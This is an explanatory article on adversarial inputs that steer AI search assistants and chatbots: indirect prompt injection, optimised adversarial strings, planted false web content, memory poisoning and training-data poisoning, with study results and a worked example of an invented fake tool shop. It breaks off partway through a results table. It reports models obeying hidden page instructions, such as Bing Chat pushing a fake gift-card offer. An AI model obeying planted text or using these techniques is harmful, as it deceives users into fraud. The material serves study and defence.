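# Adversarial inputs that manipulate AI-generated answers, and the evidence on fraud and misinformation

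## What an adversarial input is, and how changing an answer differs from evading a filter

An adversarial input is text, an image or other data that someone has crafted to make an AI model behave as they want, rather than as the model's user or operator wants. In evasion, the input makes a classifier, which sorts things into categories, choose the wrong one, as when a spam filter lets a scam email into the inbox. In output manipulation, the input targets a text generator, such as a chatbot, and changes the answer it gives to someone else who asked in good faith. A fraudster may want either, but researchers have to measure success differently for each.

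### How a model writes, and how a search assistant reads

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given everything in its context. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. In a chatbot the context usually holds the operator's standing instructions, the user's question, any documents that the software has fetched, and the part of the answer already written. For a context c and an answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ:

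P(answer | c) = P(y₁ | c) × P(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | c, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The context appears in every factor, so a sentence from a stranger's web page can change the whole answer. It enters the calculation the same way as a sentence from the user. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces many of the security holes in language-model applications to this shared channel for data and instructions. It compares the problem to the flaw behind SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form that expects a name. Developers can train a model to give the operator's instructions more weight than text from elsewhere, which makes the model less likely to obey a stranger's text but doesn't rule it out.

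An AI search assistant is a chatbot or search summary that retrieves web pages and writes an answer from them. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical pipeline. A search engine fetches candidate pages, a second program called the reranker keeps a small set of them, and a language model writes an answer from that set, with citations. Because each answer cites only a few pages, whether a page can influence the answer depends largely on whether it gets into that set.

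Engineers call the general design retrieval-augmented generation. One advantage is that an operator can add new information to answers without retraining the model. This also helps attackers, because a new page can affect answers as soon as the search engine indexes it. Training-data poisoning, placing material where developers will collect it to train a model, has no effect until the next round of training.

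### From altered images to altered answers

Evasion is the older problem, and it began with spam filters. According to Vassilev and colleagues, two groups showed in 2004 that senders could write messages that got past the simple linear classifiers then in use. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep neural networks that recognise images, and coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change to an image's pixels that would make the network predict a class of their choosing. Battista Biggio and colleagues independently developed a similar method. A year later Ian Goodfellow and colleagues made the attack faster with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, shifting each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's error. A person still recognises the original object in the altered picture.

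Write f for the classifier, x for the input, y for its correct label and d for the change. The attacker's goal is then:

**Evasion:** find a small d such that f(x + d) ≠ y.

In a targeted attack, f(x + d) must equal one particular wrong label. The change d must be small because an attacker who could change the picture without limit could replace a stop sign with a speed limit sign, and the new label would be correct. For an email or an advertisement, "small" means roughly that the message still has its intended effect on a human reader.

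In practice, attackers rarely use mathematical optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate login pages to steal passwords. The researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of optimisation.

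Researchers have since applied the optimisation methods to text generators, but the goal has to change because free text has no single correct label. Let q be a user's question, W the current web, z the attacker's page and R(q, W) the set of pages that the assistant selects. Let A be the set of answers that state the attacker's chosen claim as the assistant's own.

**Output manipulation:** find a z such that P(answer in A | q, R(q, W + z)) > P(answer in A | q, R(q, W)).

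The inequality does not require z to be small, so z can be a whole new website. The attacker does not choose q, which a stranger will type later, so an effective page has to work across many wordings of a question. Because the attacker aims to raise a probability, no single answer can show whether the attack succeeded. When the attacker poisons training data, the inequality has the same form, but z changes the model's parameters and therefore the function P itself.

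Sometimes z contains instructions addressed to the model. Placing instructions in content that a model reads while doing a task for someone else is called indirect prompt injection. In other cases z contains only false or promotional statements, published in the hope that a model will repeat them, which is called planted content. Li and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a page contains no false statements or instructions, but its author has rewritten it to suit the model's preferences among sources, for instance by adding statistics and adopting a more authoritative tone. Marketers call the general practice generative engine optimization, or GEO, and plenty of it is honest. Li and colleagues say that optimisation and manipulation here use the same mechanism but differ in intent. If so, a defence that looks for false statements or hidden instructions will miss these pages, and a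 researcher counting manipulated pages has no clear way to decide which to include.

### One fake shop, two attacks

An invented online shop, Brindlemoor Tools, accepts payment for cordless drills and ships nothing. Its owner wants to advertise on a social network whose classifier gives each advertisement a fraud score between 0 and 1 and rejects anything above 0.5. The first version scores 0.93. The owner blurs a stolen brand logo and rewords the discount claim, and the new version scores 0.41, so the advertisement runs. Shoppers see much the same offer as before, but the classifier has labelled it "acceptable" when the correct label is "fraudulent". Anyone who knows the truth about the shop would agree that the classifier was wrong.

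Now the owner goes after an AI search assistant. There is no filter to slip past in this version of the story, only a shopper who asks where to buy a cheap cordless drill. The owner publishes pages that praise the shop. Suppose a researcher puts the shopper's question to the assistant 100 times, since the same question can produce different answers, and sorts the results:

| What the answer does | Answers out of 100 |
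|---|---|
| Recommends Brindlemoor (adoption) | 30 |
| Mentions its low price but adds that no independent reviews turned up | 25 |
| Links to one of its pages as a source without naming the shop | 10 |
| Warns against it | 5 |
| Leaves it out | 30 |

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the output met the attacker's goal, so it depends on how that goal is defined. For the same 100 answers, the rate is 30% if the goal is a recommendation, 55% if a cautious mention also counts, and 70% if any appearance counts, including the five warnings. Published studies define the goal differently, so a reader can compare two success rates only after reading both definitions. Classifying the answers also requires judgement, and two careful coders can disagree about whether "low prices, though reviews are scarce" is a recommendation.

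The comparison with the unaltered web matters just as much, because models produce false statements even without an attacker. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, names hallucination as a major cause, meaning that a model fills gaps with fabricated content that sounds right. Its examples include an Air Canada chatbot that misinformed travellers, which led to a successful lawsuit against the airline. A false answer therefore doesn't prove manipulation, even when it benefits somebody. The researcher needs to know how often the assistant gave that answer before the planted pages went up.

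An attack can both evade a filter and manipulate a generated answer when the filter is itself a text generator. Suppose the social network replaces its classifier with a language model that reads each advertisement and the web page it links to, then writes "approve" or "reject" with a reason. Brindlemoor's owner adds text to the page, invisible to shoppers, that tells the model to approve. The method is indirect prompt injection, and the result is a wrong label. At least one page on the live web has carried such an attempt against an AI advertising reviewer. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* describes a similar attack in hiring, where an applicant splits an instruction across a résumé. The pieces combine when a model evaluates the document, and it recommends the applicant regardless of what the résumé shows. Success is again easy to measure in these cases, because the verdict is right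 or wrong. But the change no longer has to be small, because invisible text can be any length without a human reader noticing.

### Who attacks, who is harmed, and how NIST and OWASP classify it

In evasion, the attacker submits the item that the filter inspects, and the harm falls on the filter's operator and the people the filter protects. In output manipulation, the attacker is a third party to a conversation between a user and an assistant, and may never interact with the assistant. Vassilev and colleagues note that in many cases of indirect prompt injection the person harmed is the user. An honest tool shop also loses a sale each time Brindlemoor takes its place in an answer. A jailbreak is a different problem, because the user who talks a chatbot out of its restrictions to get something for themselves is both the attacker and the reader.

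Vassilev and colleagues first divide attacks by the type of system attacked, placing evasion under predictive AI and indirect prompt injection under generative AI. Both parts of the taxonomy use the heading "integrity violation", which means forcing a system to fail at its intended job and produce what the attacker wants, so NIST treats fooling a filter and manipulating an answer as having related goals. The taxonomy separates them by what the attacker must control. Evasion requires control of the item the model will judge, while indirect prompt injection requires control of a resource, such as a web page or document, that the model will read while running. Poisoning requires control of some of the training data.

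Vassilev and colleagues count poisoning an assistant's document collection as indirect prompt injection, even though a poisoned document may contain only false statements and no instructions, because they define the category by the channel the attack uses. A study that reserves the term for embedded instructions will therefore count fewer cases than one that follows NIST. They also list what an attacker could do with such control, including spreading misleading information to chosen targets, recommending fraudulent products and sending people to fake login pages. Researchers have demonstrated the underlying techniques, but the list doesn't include how often attackers use them for these purposes.

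OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks for developers. Its 2025 list for language-model applications ranks prompt injection first and divides it into direct injection, through the user's input, and indirect injection, through outside content such as websites and files. Neither kind requires an attacker under OWASP's definition. In one of its scenarios, a company puts an instruction into a job description to catch AI-written applications, and an honest applicant who polishes a résumé with a chatbot accidentally triggers it. The list has separate entries for misinformation and for data and model poisoning.

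OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its top ten LLM risks in August. Prompt injection is again first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), and misinformation has climbed from ninth place to seventh. Practitioners put prompt injection at the top, but it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone, while misinformation is among the leading risks by that measure. OWASP's explanation is that teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean cases reach a public database and "the public count understates the risk". That may well be right, but the count would also be low if successful attacks were rare.

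Totals of misinformation incidents also do not separate an attacker's work from the model's own mistakes. The 2026 definition covers any wrong or misleading output credible enough to influence a decision, whatever produced it. If a planted page containing no instructions fools an assistant and a shopper loses money as a result, the case falls under the same definition as an ordinary hallucination.

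### Four links from input to harm

For output manipulation to hurt someone, four things have to happen in order:

1. Someone asks a question to which the input is relevant.
2. The input reaches the model, through retrieval or through training.
3. The model adopts the claim, stating it or recommending the product as its own answer.
4. The person acts on the answer.

If N people ask, the expected number of victims is N × r × a × b, where r is the share of those questions for which the input reaches the model, a is the share of those cases in which the model adopts the claim, and b is the share of the people given such an answer who act on it. To use invented figures for Brindlemoor, suppose 10,000 people a month ask about cheap drills, the shop's pages get into the selected set for 5% of them, the assistant recommends the shop in 30% of those cases, and 2% of the people who receive the recommendation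 pay. That makes 500 exposed answers, 150 recommendations and 3 victims. A laboratory test that gives the page directly to the model measures the 30% but not the 5%. A reader who took that 30% as the share of all shoppers misled would expect 60 victims, twenty times too many. Li and colleagues observe that GEO studies typically place the optimised page directly into the model's context, which in effect sets r to 1.

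The terms are not independent. For a popular question, N is large, but r is probably tiny because the attacker's page competes with thousands of established ones. For an obscure question, such as the customer service number of a minor airline, few reliable pages may exist. In such a gap, called a data void, r and a can both be high, but hardly anyone asks the question. Manipulation that almost never works on "best cordless drill" could work quite reliably on a question that forty people ask each month, and an attacker with many such questions to target might prefer them.

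No single method observes all four links at scale. Each kind of study covers a stretch of the chain:

| Kind of evidence | Links it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Whether adoption is possible, and under what conditions | Every rate in practice |
| Controlled experiments | Adoption; retrieval too, if the test includes a search stage | Who asks, and who acts |
| Measurements of the web | Whether inputs exist that could reach a model | How often an assistant retrieves them |
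| Examination of training data | Reaching the model through training | Whether the model's answers change as a result |
| Audits, which put fixed questions to deployed chatbots | Reaching and adoption together | How many people ask those questions |
| Case reports | All four links, for one victim | How common such victims are |
| Surveys and loss figures | Asking and acting; money lost | Whether an AI answer played a part, unless someone recorded it |

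A single project can cover more than one row. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, along with results from two services that scan internet-connected machines. They confirmed 15,387 instructions aimed at AI systems, on 11,722 pages. That count shows that the material needed for the second link exists, but not how often an assistant reads one of those pages while answering someone. They then ran 5,200 trials on 13 models to test what happens once a model has read the page. Compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models reading plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. Compliance is also broader than adoption. The most common instruction in the collection asks for random numbers, and a model that obeys it fails its user without stating anything false.

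The fourth link has the least to do with the model. OWASP calls this danger overreliance, meaning that people trust generated text too much, fail to check it, and carry its errors into decisions that matter. The term describes a mechanism but doesn't provide a value for b, which surely varies with the stakes and with how easy the answer is to check. For example, someone who asks for a shop may compare three before paying, but someone who asks for a bank's phone number will probably just dial it.

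## How an input changes what a model writes

The owner of Brindlemoor Tools, the fake shop, could try to change an assistant's answers by putting instructions to the model, text computed to steer it, or ordinary false claims on a web page. The owner could also try to add a false note to the memory that an assistant keeps about a shopper, or get pages into a developer's future training data. Each method requires control of something different, and the effect can last for a single answer or for the lifetime of a model.

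### Instructions hidden in a page

Instructions and fetched pages share one context, in which the assistant's software labels each section with a role tag. These tags are special tokens that mark the text after them as coming from the operator, the user, the model itself or a tool such as web search. Developers train models not to follow instructions in text under a tool tag. But the tags are also tokens in the same sequence, and nothing in the software enforces them.

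*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the defence against SQL injection doesn't work for prompt injection. A developer can send a database the command and the user's data separately, in a parameterised query, and the database will then never run the data as a command. A language model has no separate slot for data. David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges for them, and argues that language models are inherently confusable, so developers may never remove the problem.

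In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that whose words a model obeys depends largely on the style of the text rather than on its role tags. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in five different role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same under every tag, the probe could learn only the tag's effect. They then ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Text in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as "reasoning" under the correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% with everything wrapped in user tags. Text that sounded like a user also registered mostly as user text when it was under a tool tag, where a command on a web page would appear.

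The same measure predicted whether attacks worked. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 trials in which injected text told an agent to send out private data. The attacks succeeded in 2% of the trials where the probe found the least confusion about roles and 70% of those where it found the most. This correlation could have another cause, but they also tested the effect of style directly. When they reworded text that imitated a model's reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the imitation, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

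Until 2023, researchers mostly assumed that the person typing to the model was the attacker. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions in material the model reads. They tested it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4-based search chatbot, and on applications they had built with mock search, email and memory tools. For Bing Chat, they hid instructions in the code of web pages stored on their own computer, and the chatbot read the open page through a browser sidebar. One page led it to tell the tester that they had won a gift card and needed to verify their account. The hidden instructions were to convince the user, with no method specified, and Bing Chat added a time limit to the offer on its own. Other pages produced false summaries or answers slanted to a political persona.

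Greshake and colleagues found that instructions Bing Chat blocked when a user typed them were not blocked when they came from a page, and in most cases the chatbot kept following them for the rest of the conversation. They give examples but no success rates. Instructions planted in code comments could also steer a programming assistant, but they lost much of their effect inside larger applications, where more surrounding text also influenced the output. The Bing Chat pages never went online, so the tests don't show whether a search would have found them.

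This route requires the attacker to control text that a model will read while working for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. The effect normally ends with the conversation, but a web page can affect other people whose assistants read it until someone removes it or the search engine stops returning it.

### Strings found by optimisation

Instead of writing an instruction in words, an attacker can search for whatever text makes a chosen answer most probable. Let c be the rest of the context, t the target, meaning the words that the attacker wants the model to write, and s the string that the attacker may insert. The objective is:

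**choose s to maximise log p(t | c, s) = log p(t₁ | c, s) + log p(t₂ | c, s, t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | c, s, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)**

This is the logarithm of the product from the start of the previous section, which turns the product into a sum that is easier to compute. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025), a study of how sellers could manipulate product rankings, expands the probability in the same way. Often the main difficulty is getting the model to begin the target sentence. Suppose the target is three tokens long and the model gives them probabilities of 0.02, 0.9 and 0.9, so the whole target has a probability of about 1.6%. A string that raises only the first token's probability to 0.8 raises the total to about 65%.

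In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) applied this to shopping. They made up ten coffee machines, put the list into the context of Llama-2, an open-weight model from Meta, and asked for affordable recommendations. Their target output was the number 1 followed by one product's name, which would put that product first in the answer. To find a string that would produce this output, they used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an algorithm other researchers had developed for jailbreaks. GCG starts from a row of placeholder characters. At each step, it uses the model's gradient to estimate how each possible substitution would change the target's probability, picks out promising tokens, and swaps one in at a randomly chosen position. Kumar and Lakkaraju added the string to the product's own description and ran GCG for 2,000 steps.

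One of the two promoted products cost $199, and without the added string the model almost never recommended it to someone who wanted an affordable machine. The product reached first place within 100 steps of optimising the string, and the finished string usually kept it there across 200 runs. In one answer reproduced in the paper, the model also calls the $199 machine "relatively inexpensive", although the string was not optimised to produce that description. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a model that has opened with a product tends to continue in a way that fits.

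The string was sensitive to the order of the products. Kumar and Lakkaraju had computed it with the ten machines in a fixed order. When they shuffled the list for each run, the string improved the product's position in about 40% of runs and made no difference in nearly all the others. Their other product cost $89 and usually came second without help. Once the list was shuffled, a string computed for it on the fixed order lowered its position about as often as it raised it. Reshuffling the list at every step of the computation largely fixed the problem for both products. An attacker who can't see the rest of the context can therefore prepare for some variation in it, but these tests varied only the order of ten known products and assumed that the assistant had already retrieved the product's page.

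Strings made this way tend to be a jumble of word fragments, stray punctuation and scraps of other languages, because the objective rewards only the probability of the target, not grammar or sense. Whenever a fragment scores slightly better than a word, the search selects the fragment. *StealthRank* (2025) starts from a readable sentence and adds a term for natural wording to the objective. The resulting text steers the model somewhat less effectively, but a human or a filter is less likely to notice it.

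Adversarial strings also transfer unevenly between models, because each is computed using one particular model's gradients. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), researchers computed strings on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, and tried them unchanged on seven others. The strings succeeded roughly 25% to 36% of the time within the Qwen family, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash the rate reached 7.7%, but only for strings built to work across many tasks. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of jailbreak strings, found that strings computed on Llama 3.2 worked better on a Qwen model than the Qwen model's strings did on Llama 3.2. Success also depended on the request and the individual string.

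The attacker needs a page that the assistant will read and the parameters of a model similar to the assistant's. If the target is a commercial assistant whose parameters are secret, the attacker has to compute the string on an open model, and it may not work on the target. The effect lasts while the page is up, but it probably ends sooner if the operator switches to a new model, since a string that doesn't transfer from one model family to another may well not transfer to an upgraded model.

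### False statements that a search will find

Planted content can work without instructions or gradients, but the assistant has to retrieve it and base its answer on it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) treats these as two separate conditions. The test systems turned every question and stored text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts about similar things. For each question, the system retrieved the five texts with the most similar embeddings and passed them to the model.

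- **Retrieval condition:** the planted text is among the texts that the system fetches for the question.
- **Generation condition:** given the planted text alone as context, the model produces the attacker's answer.

Meeting one condition can make it harder to meet the other. A text that only repeats the question is almost certain to be fetched but gives no answer, while a well-written false statement may not resemble the question closely enough to be fetched. Zou and colleagues therefore built each planted text from two parts, one to match the question and one to state the false answer. They had a language model write the false part, then checked it by giving a model only that text and asking it the question.

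They tested this on three standard collections of questions, each with between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts to search. From each collection they drew 100 questions with short factual answers, had GPT-4 make up a wrong answer to each, and added five planted texts per question. In the main version, the attacker could not see the collection, query the model or inspect the retrieval program. With Google's PaLM 2 writing the answers, the false answer appeared for 97% of the questions from the Natural Questions collection, and for 99% and 91% of those from the other two. Results were similar for seven other models of the time, including GPT-4. Without an attack, PaLM 2 answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly.

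Zou and colleagues also tried other kinds of text on the same questions, which allows a rare side-by-side comparison of the routes. These are the results for Natural Questions:

| What the five planted texts contained | Share of fetched texts that were planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the part that matches the question | 100% | 3% |
| Only the false statement | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction to give the false answer, including the question | 73% | 62% |
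| A string optimised to make a model give the false answer | 0% | 2% |
| Matching part and false statement together | 96% | 97% |

The optimised string failed because it didn't resemble anything a person would ask, so the system never retrieved it. The instruction worked reasonably well, but not as well as a plain falsehood. More recently, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*. They gave two Claude models a fixed set of web pages and edited one page at a time. Plain ranking claims and ready-made lists generally moved a business to the top more effectively than instructions did. The experiment deliberately left out retrieval, so the difference comes from how the model uses a page once it has it.

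The PoisonedRAG success rates count any answer that contains the attacker's words. When the researchers read the answers, GPT-4's rate fell from 97% to 92%. One of its answers repeated the false claim as something true "in an alternate universe" but then gave the real fact, so it did not adopt the claim. The attack was also less successful against an agent that could search several times before answering, succeeding on 72%, 58% and 52% of questions in the three collections.

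Of the figures in the table, the 96% in the last row is the least applicable to the open web. The researchers put their texts directly into the collection, and the retrieval program compared only wording and meaning, regardless of who had published a text. As evidence that an attacker could get texts into a real collection, they cite an estimate that someone could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. A web search engine also weighs a site's reputation, and a reranker then reorders the results. These stages may be better at stopping older forms of manipulation than newer ones. Li and colleagues cite measurements by Chen and colleagues (2026) in which AI search engines filtered out traditional search spam but let through manipulation aimed at the model that writes the answer.

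An attacker using this route must control pages, usually several, that the assistant's search can reach. The effect lasts as long as those pages keep ranking. It can wear off even if nobody removes them, if enough legitimate pages on the subject appear.

### One planted page or three

How much does it matter whether one of the five pages is planted, or three? Zou and colleagues measured this by fixing the mix themselves. On Natural Questions, again with PaLM 2, the false answer appeared in this share of cases:

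| Planted texts among the five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |

A single planted text alongside four clean ones produced the attacker's intended answer about half the time. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes PoisonedRAG as effective only when the planted texts outnumber those that state the correct answer. These findings seem to conflict, but they can both be true because a clean text may be on the right subject without stating the answer. If none of the four clean texts states it, the one planted text outnumbers the texts that do.

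Now take two questions that a shopper might ask about Brindlemoor. "Where can I buy a cheap cordless drill?" has thousands of established pages competing to answer it. "Is Brindlemoor Tools a trustworthy shop?" is a data void, since hardly anyone except the owner has written about the shop. The owner has published flattering pages for both. The retrieval chances below are invented, and for simplicity the five pages contain no planted page, one or three:

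| Planted pages among the five | Cheap drill | Is Brindlemoor trustworthy? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9% | 10% |
| One | 4% | 20% |
| Three | 0.1% | 70% |

To get the chance that the assistant repeats the owner's claim, multiply the chance of each mix by the adoption rate for that mix, and add the results. With the laboratory rates of 48% for one planted page and 84% for three:

- **Cheap drill:** 0.04 × 0.48 + 0.001 × 0.84 ≈ 0.02, or 2%.
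- **Is Brindlemoor trustworthy?** 0.20 × 0.48 + 0.70 × 0.84 ≈ 0.68, or 68%.

The void raises both factors. The chance that at least one planted page reaches the model (r in the previous section) rises from 4.1% to 90%, because few other pages compete for the five places. The chance of adoption after that, a, rises from about 49% to 76%, because the model now usually receives three pages that agree and little that contradicts them. Most of the difference here comes from retrieval. That result depends on the invented figures, but r can rise much further because it can start near zero, while the laboratory adoption rate was already close to half with a single page.

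The assistant repeats the owner's claim less often when asked a general question, but the claim can still reach about as many people if more of them ask that question. If 10,000 shoppers a month ask about cheap drills and 300 ask about Brindlemoor, about 200 people in the first group and about 205 in the second see the claim. The second group is probably worth more to a fraudster, because someone who asks whether a shop is trustworthy is often about to pay.

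The adoption rates are the weaker part of this calculation because they come from an old model answering trivia questions, and experiments on 2026 models give different figures. The rates could also be too low for a real void. Some of the clean texts in the experiment contained the right answer, whereas there may be no page that calls Brindlemoor a fraud until its first victims complain. On the other hand, an assistant could say that it found only the shop's own pages, in which case r would be high and a would be low.

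### Inputs that outlast the conversation

Many assistants now store information about their users, such as preferences, projects and standing requests, and consult it in later conversations. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues tested an attack on a simple version of this kind of memory, a notebook attached to GPT-4. A hidden instruction led the model to write part of the attack into the notebook. After they reset the model, it behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the last conversation. It then read the note and came under the attacker's influence again.

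*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, sets out the cycle formally. Let Mₜ be the memory after conversation t, τₜ everything that happened in that conversation, xₜ the user's request and cₜ what the assistant recalls for it:

**Reading:** cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)  **Writing:** Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

The retrieval step ρ selects relevant memories before a conversation starts, and the update step U rewrites the memory after the conversation ends. If the assistant reads a planted page in conversation t, the page becomes part of τₜ and can enter the memory Mₜ. It can then influence conversation t + 1, which feeds the next update, so a false note can lead to more notes consistent with it.

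The attacker doesn't need access to the assistant's memory. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who controls only a document or page that the user's assistant will process, and who takes no part in later conversations. For the attack to work, the assistant must write the false memory, retrieve it later for a relevant request, and act on it. In the paper's mildest example, a marketing page causes an assistant to note that the user prefers a certain brand of drink, and the assistant favours that brand when the user next asks for shopping advice. A stranger's text from a web page now appears to be the user's own preference, which an assistant has good reason to respect.

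In some products the model saves memories itself during the conversation, but in others a separate program reads the exchange afterwards and decides what to keep. Pulipaka and colleagues point out that in the second case a defence can't block the save while the assistant is reading the page, because the saving happens later. GPT-5.5 saved such notes in up to 99.8% of attempts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved them in 15 of 200 when they concerned actions to take. The researchers mostly tested retrieval and use separately, starting from memories already in place, so a reader has to multiply those rates by the rate of saving before comparing assistants.

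Even a low writing rate can matter, because one false note can affect many conversations. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant saves the note 7.5% of the time, that the user later has 40 conversations in which it would be relevant, and that it influences the answer in half of them. Each user whose assistant reads the page once then receives 1.5 influenced answers on average. Having the assistant save and recall less would reduce the risk but could make it worse at long tasks. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that the eager saving and recall that expose an assistant to poisoning also make it better at such tasks. A false note stays until the user or the software deletes it, even if the page that planted it disappears the same day. Marketers could exploit this persistence, and Microsoft's security researchers have reported on recommendations being planted in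 AI memory for profit.

To poison training data, an attacker must control some of the text that a developer will collect. Poisoning changes the model's parameters, so it can affect every user for as long as the model stays in use. Researchers have produced such changes in experiments, though Zou and colleagues note that poisoning is difficult when an operator uses a model released by a large company.

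### What can be proved about manipulation

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) present an impossibility proof about instructions hidden in data. They consider models that process trusted instructions and untrusted content through the same internal machinery. They prove that such a model cannot guarantee that its control decisions depend only on what the untrusted text means, and never on how someone has encoded it. Control decisions include refusing a request, permitting the use of a tool and saving a memory. An optimised string would break the guarantee if it added no meaning to a request but switched the model from refusing to complying.

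The argument has three steps. The first concerns how well anyone could tell, from the model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether the text came from a trusted source. If the two sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is:

**P(error) = ½ × (1 − TV)**

The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the two sets of representations are. It is 0 when they are distributed identically and 1 when they don't overlap at all. At a TV of 0.98, even a perfect judge would be wrong 1% of the time. The two sets certainly overlap at the model's first layer, because a word like "the" gets the same embedding whoever wrote it. For deeper layers, where the surrounding text has altered the representation, Pant and colleagues assume that some overlap remains and cite the success of known attacks as support. They then show that untrusted text feeds into the calculations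 behind control decisions whenever the model attends to it at all. One meaning can also have infinitely many encodings, and a finite amount of training can't certify the model's behaviour on all of them.

They conclude from this that no defence working only inside the shared machinery can guarantee complete protection. The result doesn't apply if separate networks process trusted and untrusted text and connect only through a restricted interface, if the architecture blocks untrusted text from reaching the control calculations, or if a program outside the model decides which actions to allow.

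Those designs would do little against planted content. The property Pant and colleagues define allows the meaning of untrusted text to influence the model, because an assistant could not otherwise learn anything from a web page. False praise for Brindlemoor works entirely through its meaning, so a model that satisfied the property perfectly could read three flattering pages about the shop, obey no hidden instruction, and still tell a shopper to buy there.

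The proof shows only that the risk can't be zero in the systems it covers, so an attack could work one time in ten or one time in ten billion. An attacker can use the optimisation objective to search for a string, and Kumar and Lakkaraju showed that the search can succeed on Llama-2, but neither the formula nor the experiment measures how many sellers have tried it. In the Brindlemoor calculation, the retrieval chances and the number of people asking had to be made up. Real values, and any estimate of the money lost, have to come from studying the web, deployed assistants and the people who use them.

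## Experiments that plant false content

Since 2025 researchers have run experiments similar to PoisonedRAG on newer models, with questions about shopping, money and health instead of trivia. Most of these experiments stay off the live web, because a fake product in a search index could mislead real shoppers. The researchers save pages from a real search, alter some of the copies and give the set to a model. Everything else stays fixed, so a change in the answer suggests that the alteration caused it. But these experiments don't test whether an attacker could get the page retrieved, which is the hardest part of the attack. A few journalists, academics and marketers have instead published false pages and waited for search engines to find them.

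In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) trace this line of work to two studies from 2024. Samuel Pfrommer and colleagues planted instructions in web pages that changed the order in which a conversational search engine listed existing brands. Fredrik Nestaas and colleagues then promoted invented products in commercial AI search engines. In both studies, the planted text included instructions on what to recommend, which a filter can look for. Most of the 2026 experiments instead plant text that reads like an ordinary review or article.

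### Altering saved copies of real pages

Luo and Chen built their benchmark, FORGE, after a Chinese television programme exposed companies that were getting fake brands into AI recommendations. It covers 225 products and services in 15 categories, from smartphones to restaurants in Shenzhen. Each request is written in Chinese and calls for five recommendations. In April 2026 they ran a live search for each request and saved the first ten usable pages. In the standard attack, they replace the name of the brand featured most on each of the top three pages with an invented one. The page keeps its address and style, and any praise for the real brand now applies to the invented one.

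Each of 12 models then answered each request once. Luo and Chen count a model as "fooled" when the invented name appears in the answer that the user sees:

**fooled rate = fooled answers ÷ (number of models × number of products)**

The fake brand appeared in 1,154 of the 2,700 answers (42.7%). Matching on the name could in principle also count warnings against the brand, so Luo and Chen checked how the answers used it. The brand was in the numbered list of recommendations in 99% of the answers that named it, and none of the apparent warnings they inspected was a warning against it. When the models read the unaltered pages, the name appeared in none of 275 answers. The share of answers naming the brand is therefore close to the share that adopted it as a recommendation. The brand ranked first in 57% of the answers that named it.

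Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, gave the model more freedom by letting it decide what to search for and search again before answering. In their framework, SearchGEO, a program between the model and the search engine inserts the attacker's pages into the ten results for the first search and for closely related ones. Other searches return clean results. The 44 questions concern health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each model answered every question once with clean results and six times under attack, for a total of 308 cases per model, 264 of them attacks. A separate language model judged whether each answer recommended the attacker's product.

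The attacks fall into five modes, the first of which has two versions:

| Attack mode | What the attacker fakes | Success rate, average of 13 models | Success rate, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text, written as an instruction | Text that human readers can't see, telling the model what to recommend | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden text, written as a fact | A false statement in the same hidden places | 2.4% | 18.2% |
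| Misleading snippet | The short summary in the search results makes the claim, but the page doesn't | 1.2% | 2.3% |
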